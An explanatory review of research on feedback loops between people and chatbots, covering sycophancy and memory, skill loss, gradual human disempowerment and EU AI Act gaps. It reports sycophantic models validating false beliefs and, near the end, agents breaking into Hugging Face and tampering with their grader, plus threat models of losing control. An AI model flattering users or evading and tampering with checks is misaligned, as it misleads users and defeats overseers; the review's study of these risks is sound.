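Careful reasoning may not protect users from a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, and argues that even this user can become confident in a false belief when the chatbot favours validating messages. An experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) provides some evidence from real people. Participants used a chatbot while trying to discover a hidden rule, and the chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the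 truth.

### How often this happens

Nobody knows how common such spirals are. *Technological folie à deux* reports that two of its authors have seen similar dynamics in British mental health clinics, in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The Human Line Project, which collects reports of such cases, had documented almost 300, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling*.

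These reports are reason to take the mechanism seriously, but they can't show how often it occurs or, in most cases, even what caused what. Someone becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania. Dividing the 300 cases by ChatGPT's user numbers wouldn't give a rate either, since many cases must go unreported and some reported ones may have had other causes. Dohnány and colleagues say the prevalence is unclear both among vulnerable people and in the general population. The estimates they cite for how common it is to use chatbots for companionship or emotional support range from 2 to 24 per cent, and most of that use may be harmless.

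### Whether memory makes chatbots more sycophantic

Experiments can test one link in this loop directly by asking a model the same question with and without a user's history. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real histories. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done something wrong.

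The table shows how often that happened when the model had no history, and the estimated change in percentage points when it also read a student's conversations or a memory profile summarising them.

| Model | No history | Conversations added | Memory profile added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
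| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, a profile summarising the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Some of the effect of long conversations had nothing to do with the user. Adding unrelated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

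Conversation length alone may have little effect on sycophancy in larger models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes 80,433 trials by Prasad, not yet peer reviewed, in which longer conversations reliably increased sycophancy only in the smaller models among the six tested. Whether the earlier conversation contained mostly agreement or mostly correction mattered much more.

If so, a memory system that discards corrections should make matters worse. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recalling Too Well* with simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked a model a related question and measured how often it switched from the correct answer it had given without any history to the one the misconception suggested. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 with the full conversation and with notes from three commercial memory systems.

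| What GPT-5.2 read | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The large effect is on moral choices, where a model that has read a note about the user's principles may treat the question as a request for advice that fits those principles. The notes also seem to record what the user said but not the assistant's reply. With Mem0, the rate on moral choices was 43.7 per cent when the assistant had supported the misconception in the earlier conversation and 42.1 per cent when it had criticised the misconception. The rate fell to 6.9 per cent when the user had accepted the criticism.

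Memory also passed on correct beliefs. When the user had been right, notes led models to correct 72 to 87 per cent of their wrong answers on moral choices and 38 to 43 per cent on science. The effect of memory therefore depends heavily on what it contains. Similarly, participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments learned from both accurate and biased algorithms.

In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, full conversations did increase sycophancy. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave sycophantic answers 19 per cent of the time with no history, 33 per cent with the full conversation and 32 to 43 per cent across seven memory systems. Much of the increase therefore came from showing the model the user's earlier remarks in any form. The design of the memory system mattered more when a user's preference conflicted with verified evidence. In those cases, the model followed the preference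 40 per cent of the time with the full conversation, 17 per cent with the memory system A-Mem and 98 per cent with another, SuperMemory.

Saved notes can also stay in use after a user's opinions change. When users had changed a preference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on the outdated one in 16 per cent of cases when given the full conversation and 49 per cent when using a system called LightMem, so here memory faded too slowly. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines a related risk in AI agents that can save a user's claims in a lasting profile, where agreeing with a claim once could turn it into a standing assumption.

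Pulipaka and colleagues report a median sycophancy failure rate of 97 per cent across 18 models, with GPT-5.2 lowest at 59 per cent. They built the test by searching for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was sycophantic. Because the cases were selected for failure, the results can't show how often models fail in real use, although the researchers say the scenarios approximate that risk. The test provides better evidence about remedies. When they supplied only notes closely related to the question, average sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20 to 97 per cent.

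These experiments show that memory often increases sycophancy, by amounts that vary widely with the model and the memory system. They don't show whether it does so in ChatGPT, because companies don't let outsiders test their memory features in this way. They also measure only the model's answers, not how people change in response.

### Trials that followed people for weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. The researchers asked those with a chatbot to discuss personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks, and 84 per cent completed all 12. The main finding is in the title. Because the researchers assigned each chatbot's manner, the trial tests how sycophancy affects people, but not how people's reactions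 might make a chatbot more sycophantic.

People can become more attached to a chatbot even as its novelty wears off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which chatbots that sought a relationship with the user made people sadder about ending conversations, although the chatbots' appeal declined over the same period. The effect was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, so a developer who kept increasing this quality would eventually get less attachment.

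Not every study finds growing attachment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 study, which predates ChatGPT, in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. As time went on, they liked it less and told it less about themselves, and they didn't come to see it as a friend. The paper also describes a four-week study of GPT-4o in which people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The effects were small, and the reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots for longer.

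None of these trials seems to have compared users who had saved memory on with users who had it off. That comparison would show whether the sycophancy measured in models' answers has effects on users that build up over time.

### When many separate loops become one

Saved memory can change many users' views without moving the average view much. Suppose it shifts each of a million users' views by about 1 point, in random directions. The shifts mostly cancel, and the average typically moves by about 0.001 points. If a single model update shifts everyone by 0.1 points in the same direction, the average also moves by 0.1 points. The average then moves a hundred times as far, although each person moves only a tenth as much.

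Shared models make such common shifts possible. When OpenAI released the April update, it had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality for all of them. Training on ratings links these users further, because a preference for flattery among those who rate answers also changes the model for those who never do. Everyone moved to the new version within two days, so someone who wanted a second opinion from a friend's ChatGPT would soon have got the same flattery.

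Private loops between people and their chatbots can also become linked when people talk to each other. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits people form with chatbots spread through their exchanges with others. Someone who gets used to constant agreement from a chatbot might come to expect it from friends, including those who don't use chatbots.

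A shared model is also easier to repair than saved notes. OpenAI reversed the April update for all its users in about a day, but restoring the old weights doesn't delete notes saved while the update was live. If the flattering model had encouraged someone's bad business plan, a note about the plan could still have influenced the restored model. OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts of the incident whether it checked for this.

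### Why personal memory might push users apart

Personal memory can make a shared model influence each user differently. Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate how closely explanations of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, matched their own views. On average, giving either of the two tested models a student's conversations made no significant difference. But when a model inferred the student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it made no inference. Liberal and conservative students could therefore get different explanations of the same policy.

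A chatbot that only matches its users' views doesn't push them further apart. Suppose two users hold views of −1 and +1, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's answer in every round. If the chatbot always answers 0, the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.7 in ten rounds. If it repeats each user's own view, the gap stays at 2. The gap grows only if the chatbot exaggerates their views. If each answer is one and a half times the user's view, the gap reaches about 3.3 in ten rounds. But even exact mirroring would remove a common influence that might otherwise have brought the users together.

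Both effects could occur at once. After the April episode, OpenAI argued that a single default can't suit every user and promised more personalisation, including a choice of personalities. Chatbots could then be equally agreeable to everyone while agreeing with different views. This would make people's experience of AI more alike but their beliefs more different. It is still unknown whether this is happening, because Jain and colleagues measured explanations and not users' later opinions.

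## Can people still correct the system once they rely on it?

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o because users could still tell praise from an honest opinion. Corrections like this depend on people who can judge a model's answers without its help. An endoscopist who can find a growth in the bowel unaided may notice when the software misses one, but a colleague who has stopped looking won't. If relying on AI erodes these skills, the feedback loop between people and models loses damping, because people notice fewer of the mistakes that would lower their trust. The loop also loses an anchor, because fewer people check the facts for themselves.

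People can become less accurate even if they don't stop checking the truth entirely. In the toy example with two numbers, their typical error roughly tripled when they checked a tenth as much.

A person's skill also benefits others. In the working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. A mechanic who works out why one van won't start also learns something about vans in general, and some of that reaches other mechanics. If an AI tells her what is wrong with the van, she saves the effort but adds nothing to what the others know. Taking the advice can be sensible for each mechanic even if the shared knowledge shrinks as a result.

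### A model of human cognition, data and models

Wu, Kang and colleagues model epistemic collapse with three equations, for the rates of change of human cognition (H), data quality (Q) and model capability (M), where u denotes reliance on AI. They claim that the system has three regimes, which they call co-evolutionary enhancement, fragile equilibrium and degenerative convergence. In the last, the system settles at a poor equilibrium with little diversity. Their simulation moves towards this state as reliance increases.

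For reliance to tip the system over, the healthy equilibrium would have to become unstable or disappear. If u is fixed, small disturbances to Q and M grow or shrink at rates λ that satisfy

λ² + fβαu × λ + edαu = 0

where d, e, f, α and β are positive constants from the equations. The two roots add up to −fβαu, which is negative, and their product is edαu, which is positive. Both roots therefore have negative real parts, and disturbances die out at every positive level of reliance. If all the constants equal 1, a disturbance shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in 20 units of time when u is 0.1, but in only 2 units when u is 1. In that example, people who rely on AI more have a system that recovers faster.

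As reliance rises, the equilibrium gets worse along a curve, and the threshold that Wu, Kang and colleagues report is where that curve is steepest. The rapid decline there could still do a lot of harm, but people who cut their reliance should move back along the same curve to a better equilibrium.

M also never appears in the equation for H, so a more capable model can't change how people think unless someone changes u by hand. The equations therefore describe what follows from a given level of reliance, but not how people come to rely on AI. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) propose a comparable model of shared online archives in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*. They list skill reduction among the risks, but also expect the loop to bring benefits, such as faster-growing archives and easier learning.

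### How a population could get stuck

The model by Frigerio and colleagues includes the missing step, because people in it choose whether to use AI. The rewards are

working alone: b_h × s

working with AI: b_a − c × x

where s is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and x is the share of people using AI. The constants b_h and b_a set the benefit of each way of working, and c is the penalty for producing work like everyone else's. Skill rises towards 1 while someone works alone and falls towards a minimum, η, while they use AI. From time to time people compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

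Suppose b_h is 1, b_a is 0.6, c is 0.25 and η is 0. If nobody uses AI, everyone has full skill and earns 1 by working alone, while the first person to try AI would earn only 0.6. If everyone uses AI, they each earn 0.35, but they have lost their skill, so anyone who tries working alone earns nothing at first. Both situations are stable, though people are much better off in the first.

This produces hysteresis, which means that reversing a cause doesn't reverse its effect. In the simplest version of the model, AI use stays low as AI's benefit, b_a, slowly rises, then jumps once b_a passes 0.925. If b_a then falls, most people keep using AI until b_a drops below 0.325. A small improvement in AI could therefore tip the population into widespread use, but AI's benefit would have to fall by about two thirds to tip it back.

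The population can get stuck in this way only if

b_h(1 − η) / (1 + ρ) − c > 8m

Here m is the rate at which people change their way of working for no particular reason, and ρ compares how fast skills change with how often people switch. If people switch constantly, ρ is close to 0, and those working alone today are hardly more skilled than anyone else. If people rarely switch, those who work alone stay skilled, and others can see that working alone is still worthwhile.

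The range of b_a in which the population can get stuck shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96 when ρ is about 1, and disappears when ρ is about 2.76. Frigerio and colleagues calculate ρ as 0.69 times how long people typically keep to a choice, divided by the half-life of an unpractised skill. They cite half-lives of weeks to months. With a half-life of three months, the population could no longer get stuck if people kept to their choices for about a year.

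The trap also disappears if people keep enough of their skill while using AI. With the same numbers and ρ close to 0, the population can't get stuck if AI users keep at least 73 per cent of full skill. When ρ is 1, they need to keep only 47 per cent.

In this model, anyone who practises regains their skill. AI use locks in because people judge a way of working by what others currently earn from it, rather than by how well they would do themselves after a few months of practice. A worker who thought ahead, or an employer who paid for retraining, could break the lock-in. Frigerio and colleagues accept that a different rule for making choices could change the results.

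Average skill may be a poor guide to whether anyone can still catch mistakes. In a population where 40 per cent use AI and average skill is 0.6, everyone could be near 0.6, or most people could be close to either 1 or 0. The second population is more unequal, but it has experts who could find a model's errors, which helps only if others listen to them.

### Whether lost skill can come back

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim, that lost skill itself is practically irreversible. They track human capability, H, and delegation, D, which is the share of tasks that people hand to AI:

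rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of change of D = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do and forget when they delegate. In the second, they delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when other people delegate. A K of 1 means the AI matches a human expert.

The authors report a critical threshold at a K of about 0.85. In simulations with 100 people, human capability stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80. It is 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They give GPT-4 a K of 0.86, just past the threshold, by averaging its results on four tests, including medical and bar exams. But a bar exam result doesn't measure how much work lawyers hand over to the model.

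This threshold, too, is the steepest part of a curve. In the equations, the state in which people keep all their skill and delegate nothing stays stable until K reaches 1. The decline comes earlier in the simulation because random events push individuals into dependence one at a time. Park and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call the threshold a hypothesis rather than an established fact. But their model, unlike Wu, Kang and colleagues' equations, has two stable states, so it can tip from one to the other.

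The claim of irreversibility depends on the factor (H + ε), which makes learning slow for people who have little skill to build on. Park and colleagues say that recovery takes about 1/(αε), and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equation doesn't support that formula. If people stop delegating, D is 0 and the equation can be solved exactly. The table gives the time to get from no skill to half of full skill.

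| ε | Time by the formula 1/(αε) | Time by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4/α | 1.4/α |
| 0.01 | 100/α | 4.6/α |

Recovery starts slowly but speeds up as skill returns. Park and colleagues' sensitivity test also shows this, since making ε 25 times smaller lengthened recovery only from 28.0 to 77.8 units of time. A person who delegates completely loses 99 per cent of a skill in 4.6/β units of time. If people learn as fast as they forget, regaining half the skill from nothing therefore takes about as long as losing nearly all of it.

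Recovery could still take centuries if α were small enough, but then everyone would learn slowly, including people who had never used AI. A small ε is plausible for a profession whose last practitioners have retired, so nobody is left to teach it. It is much less plausible for one person who can take lessons, and Park and colleagues set ε to 0.25 for individuals and 0.01 for institutions.

While the AI remains available, their model resembles Frigerio and colleagues'. People with little skill get better results by delegating, so they delegate and don't practise. The dependent state is stable for any value of K, and how fast people relearn matters only once they stop delegating.

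People might also use the time they save to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill. When AI could do only one of the two tasks and people spent all the time they saved on the other, their average capability rose slightly above the level without AI. Both skills collapsed when AI could do both tasks. The test doesn't account for people finding a third activity, but it shows that the benefit depends on there being something worthwhile that AI can't yet do.

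### Evidence that people lose skills

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate, β, from one study in each of four fields.

| Skill | What the study found, as Park and colleagues report it | Fitted rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Exam scores 17% lower after four sessions with GPT-4 | 4.7% per session |
| Colonoscopy | Detection rate 21% lower after 12 weeks with AI | 2% per week |
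| Finding one's way | Correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory over three years | 1% per month |
| Flying | 38% of pilots failed basic awareness tasks after long autopilot use | 0.2% per month |

The colonoscopy study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), is the most worrying because it concerns experienced professionals doing their ordinary work. It measured how often 19 endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without AI. The detection rate fell from 28 per cent of patients to about 22 per cent, a relative fall of 21 per cent. But the study compared results before and after clinics introduced AI, and didn't randomly assign doctors to use it, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

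One measurement after 12 weeks also can't show how skill changes later. At Park and colleagues' rate of 2 per cent a week, an endoscopist who delegated everything would have about 36 per cent of their skill left after a year. The decline could just as well level off, or the skill could return after a few weeks of working without the software. Park and colleagues accept that fitting a rate to a single measurement doesn't test the model.

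The mathematics experiment, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), compared students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 with students who didn't. The first group did worse on a later exam, which shows that they learned less from their practice sessions, but not necessarily that they forgot anything they already knew. Park and colleagues nevertheless treat the whole difference as forgetting. The difference disappeared when the chatbot gave hints instead of answers.

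The other two rates are harder to defend. Park and colleagues converted a 38 per cent failure rate among pilots into a 38 per cent loss of ability for the average pilot. That would be right only if the pilots who failed had lost the ability entirely and the rest had lost none, but some may have fallen just below the pass mark. The pilots' manual skills, which they still used, had held up well. For navigation, Park and colleagues turned the correlation into a 30 per cent decline, but it shows only that people who used GPS more tended to do worse, not how much anyone's memory declined.

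Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint about people writing essays, popularized the phrase "cognitive debt" for this worry. It relies heavily on recordings of brain activity, but people would presumably show less activity when a tool does part of the work, even if they lost no skill. To establish a loss of skill, researchers would need to test people's writing without the tool weeks later and compare it with the writing of similar people who never had the tool.

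Park and colleagues also fitted their model to PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, whose average mathematics score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. With three parameters, the model accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation across 15 countries. But they used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and the scores end in the year ChatGPT came out, so the results are at best evidence about phones and the internet. They also say the fit doesn't establish a cause.

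However, some evidence suggests that working with AI can improve people's own skills. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people learned from AI explanations when they had to reach their own decision. Ready-made recommendations improved their immediate decisions but didn't produce comparable learning. They also cite *Coach Not Crutch* by Lira and colleagues, which reports that AI can improve people's writing skill even though it reduces their effort. In Glickman and Sharot's dots task, people who worked with an accurate algorithm got better at making their own estimates.

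AI's effect on skill seems to depend on whether the tool leaves people something to practise. This is a reason to doubt that people lose skills at a single rate, since a product's design could change the rate as much as the type of skill does. Frigerio and colleagues caution that the experiments don't show whether short-term effects become lasting losses.

People can also fail to correct a model even when they haven't lost any skill. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 42 per cent of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. Some of them may never have had the skill to spot the error, and others may have had it but trusted the AI. More practice would help the first group, but the second would need a reason to check the AI's diagnoses.

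### From lost skills to lost influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. In their account, governments and markets serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and boycotting. People also have implicit influence because institutions need their labour and thinking. For example, a government that relies on taxes from wages has to keep its population reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work.

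For example, people can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and customers have money because they do useful work themselves. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. If AI does most of the work, this money no longer goes to workers by default. Strikes lose their force when employers have an alternative to human workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say.

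Competition could drive this process even if nobody wants the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to firms that let AI decide. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Skills can then decline before anyone uses the AI, whereas in the other models people lose skill by using it. For example, a hospital that expects software to read all its scans in ten years may train fewer radiologists now. It will then need the software more, even if the software is worse than expected.

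People might remain prosperous for a long time while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when human wealth grows but people control a shrinking share of the economy. They call it absolute disempowerment when people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They think the loss of influence could become irreversible and might end in human extinction.

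Chatbot users might see an earlier stage of this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If the teams win on efficiency but their work expresses different values from those of people working without AI, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

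Labour's share of US income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, despite extensive automation. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that new work keeps replacing the work that machines take over. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, while AI may compete with them at nearly all cognitive work. If they are right, we could not foresee a fall in labour's share from its steady record, because that steadiness depended on people having more complex work to move into.

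The argument's weakest claim is that institutions have served people only because they need them. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments that depend on their votes pay them pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that working people run and finance the states that pay these pensions, so pensions don't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. But they do suggest that explicit rights can protect people with little economic leverage, at least for a while.

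### Objections about resistance and recovery

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. In one such account, people hand their decisions to AI systems and never challenge them. But people do object when a technology harms them, and they could slow it down.

Kulveit and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection. They argue that the pressures on the economy, culture and government reinforce each other. Voters might want to protect jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profits on influencing policy and public opinion. This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it must. The outcome depends on how early people object and how much leverage they still have, so a strike by radiologists would work better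 before the hospital buys software that can do their work.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation isn't the same as permanent loss of control. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The paper divides the route to permanent disempowerment into three steps, in which people transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence. The studies of skill loss bear mainly on the second step, and the model by Frigerio and colleagues suggests how the third might happen but doesn't show that it will.

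People could also lose the ability to correct the system. *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era* (Nguyen, 2026) models institutions' ability to tell new knowledge from recombined old knowledge as a stock that can run down. In the baseline simulation, institutions fall into a "governance trap", where this ability has run down, before AI-generated material does its worst damage to research. By the time the damage was obvious, they would have lost some of their ability to recognise its cause. The result depends on Nguyen's assumptions about how this ability declines, but a right to change the rules would not be enough to protect it.

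### Whether AI's need for people would protect them

A more hopeful possibility is that AI systems will keep needing people, which would give an advantage to systems that help people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test this with a model of natural selection among AI lineages, which are families of systems that share the same weights and infrastructure. A behaviour becomes more common because the systems that show it are copied more, without the systems having to plan anything.

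Helping people uses resources that a system could have used to spread. Helpful systems can still spread more in the long run, because a shared fault may shut down a whole family of systems at once, and people may prefer to restore the ones that helped them. In an example with invented numbers, a helpful family grows by half in a good year and a self-directed one doubles. The next year, a fault shuts down every system. The table shows the size of each family after both years, starting from 1.

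| What happens after the fault | Helpful family | Self-directed family |
|---|---|---|
| People restore all helpful systems and a tenth of the others | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| People can't tell them apart and restore 55% of each | 0.83 | 1.1 |
| The systems restore themselves completely | 1.5 | 2 |

Selection favours helpful behaviour only if people can recognise it and the systems depend on people for repair. Lo and Zhao find a threshold for each condition. If people's judgement is too inaccurate, selection doesn't favour any helpful behaviour, even among systems that can't repair themselves. The same is true if the systems can repair themselves well enough, even when people's judgement is perfect. People who have lost the skill to evaluate an AI's work would presumably fall below the first threshold.

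Both conditions can also weaken over time. Judging AI systems takes effort but benefits everyone, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. And as the number of AI systems grows, each one gets a smaller share of the limited help people can give.

Stricter control doesn't necessarily solve this. In Lo and Zhao's model, when people's evaluations are imperfect, very strong penalties can favour systems that appear helpful, or that evade the checks, over systems that really are helpful. Lo and Zhao cite the July 2026 incident in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

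In the model, if AI systems depend on people for repairs, that dependence gives people some protection even when their judgement is poor. As the human population shrinks, people make fewer repairs, so the AI population shrinks too and does less harm. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI then can't drive human numbers to zero. But this protects only people's survival, and it ends once the systems can repair themselves.

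## Where current AI rules and safety frameworks miss mutual adaptation

If users lose the skill to catch a model's mistakes, the law could still require someone else to look for them. Critics argue that current laws and safety tests are badly suited to this, because most assess one AI system at a time, usually before release, and assume its users won't change. If the harm comes from how people and models change after the assessment, it could grow even if every system passes.

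The EU's AI Act has a rule on feedback loops and requires some companies to monitor their systems after release, so the critics are partly wrong about it. But these duties cover what happens to the AI system and little of what happens to its users. The EU has also just postponed many of them.

### The critics' case

Trivedi and colleagues use the term "train-test-deploy gap" for the difference between how well a model performs on past data and how well it performs once others react to it. In Hardt's video example, the first model's prediction was exactly right for the data collected before release, but 5 minutes too low once the platform acted on it.

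More testing doesn't close this gap if the tests stay the same whatever the model does. Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a set of test situations plus a scoring rule, and call it static if the situations don't depend on the model being tested. By this definition, a fixed set of 10,000 questions is as static as a fixed set of 100. Some safety tests include simulated people or other AI systems, but these usually follow a script, so they can't learn to trust the model or stop checking its work.

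People can still be harmed when the gap is small. Retraining eventually closes the gap in Hardt's example, but people's viewing has doubled by then. Trivedi and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that measuring what a person and an AI achieve together can't reveal slow changes in what the person learns. Someone would have to test the person alone to find those changes.

Under risk-based regulation, lawmakers sort AI systems by how dangerous they seem and set stricter duties for the riskier ones. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this treats risk as a fixed property of a product. But risk also depends on how companies and users behave, and they change their behaviour in response to the rules.

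In Paz's main scenario, a regulator requires bias audits and human oversight for AI that makes important decisions, such as whom to hire. Companies respond by splitting each decision among several tools and a human reviewer, so that no single tool counts as high-risk. The tools look acceptable individually, but together they discriminate, and the reviewer sees only the candidates the software let through. Smaller companies that can't afford the paperwork leave the market, while the regulator's records show excellent compliance.

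Paz says that this pattern has occurred repeatedly, but the paper documents no cases. It is also mainly about companies adapting to regulators, rather than users and models adapting to each other. The simplest version of the trick shouldn't work in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists software that filters job applications as high-risk, and a listed tool that profiles people can't avoid that label by doing only preparatory work. Paz's more general point is harder to dismiss, because auditing each part separately can miss what the parts do together.

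### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The AI Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones. These include AI used in hiring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy and robustness, addresses feedback loops by requiring providers to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" as far as possible. But this applies only to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. A provider that retrains its model in-house and sells a new fixed version every year could argue that no version learns once it is on the market, even though the same feedback loop would continue more slowly.

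The rule also covers only feedback loops in which a system's outputs affect its own inputs. It would not apply if a hospital's software never learned from the doctors who use it, but the doctors got worse at reading scans because they relied on it.

It is less clear which errors count as "biased". A passage in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* mentions feedback loops in connection with biases that could lead to discrimination. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes them more broadly, as one reason the data a model receives in use can come to differ from its training data. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, whether or not they continue to learn. That requirement might apply if a loop made a system less accurate without causing discrimination.

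A recent amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), again mentions loops in which outputs influence later inputs. It lets companies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in AI systems that aren't high-risk, especially where such loops exist. It expressly does not require companies to look for this bias.

### When a change triggers a new assessment

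Providers must have a high-risk system reassessed after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes this as "a change to an AI system" after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The original assessment is therefore the baseline, and a change in the users doesn't count, however large.

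Even changes to software can slip past this test when several systems work together. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) illustrates this with an invented hospital. (CERRE is a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft. Both supported or contributed to the series, but CERRE says that they aren't responsible for its contents.) The hospital uses four AI systems from different companies, and each has passed its own assessment:

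| System | What it does | What it uses from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk before surgery | Nothing |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | A's risk score |
| C | Warns when a patient is deteriorating afterwards | A's risk score, to decide how readily to sound an alarm |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of deterioration |

The company behind A then releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This probably isn't a substantial modification, because the company declared it in advance. But the scores B and C receive now mean something different from the scores their makers tested them on. C may start to miss patients in trouble, although nobody has changed it. The risk to patients has changed even though no single system has changed enough to need a new assessment.

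The hospital could trace this problem because A's scores pass to B and C through its own computers. It would be much harder to trace if A's scores had gradually changed how the nurses judged patients and then how they reacted to C's alarms.

General-purpose chatbots are harder still to fit into the rules, because they usually have no original assessment as a baseline. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel staff still rank job candidates themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk hiring system. If so, many ordinary employers would take on a provider's duties. If not, a chatbot could influence thousands of hiring decisions without anyone assessing it for that purpose.

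### Monitoring, incidents and systemic risk

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The critics therefore overstate their case when they claim that regulators look only at systems before release. This duty comes closest to what the critics want, but it is weakened by the Act's definition of performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose. Under that definition, a provider can monitor its software carefully for years without asking whether the people who use it could still do the job without it.

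Providers must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights, even if the system led to them only indirectly. Such reports work well for sudden failures. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, drew complaints within days, though it isn't obvious that flattery would have met the legal definition. Incident reports are less suited to gradual harms, such as a profession losing its judgement, because nobody can say on which day the loss happened.

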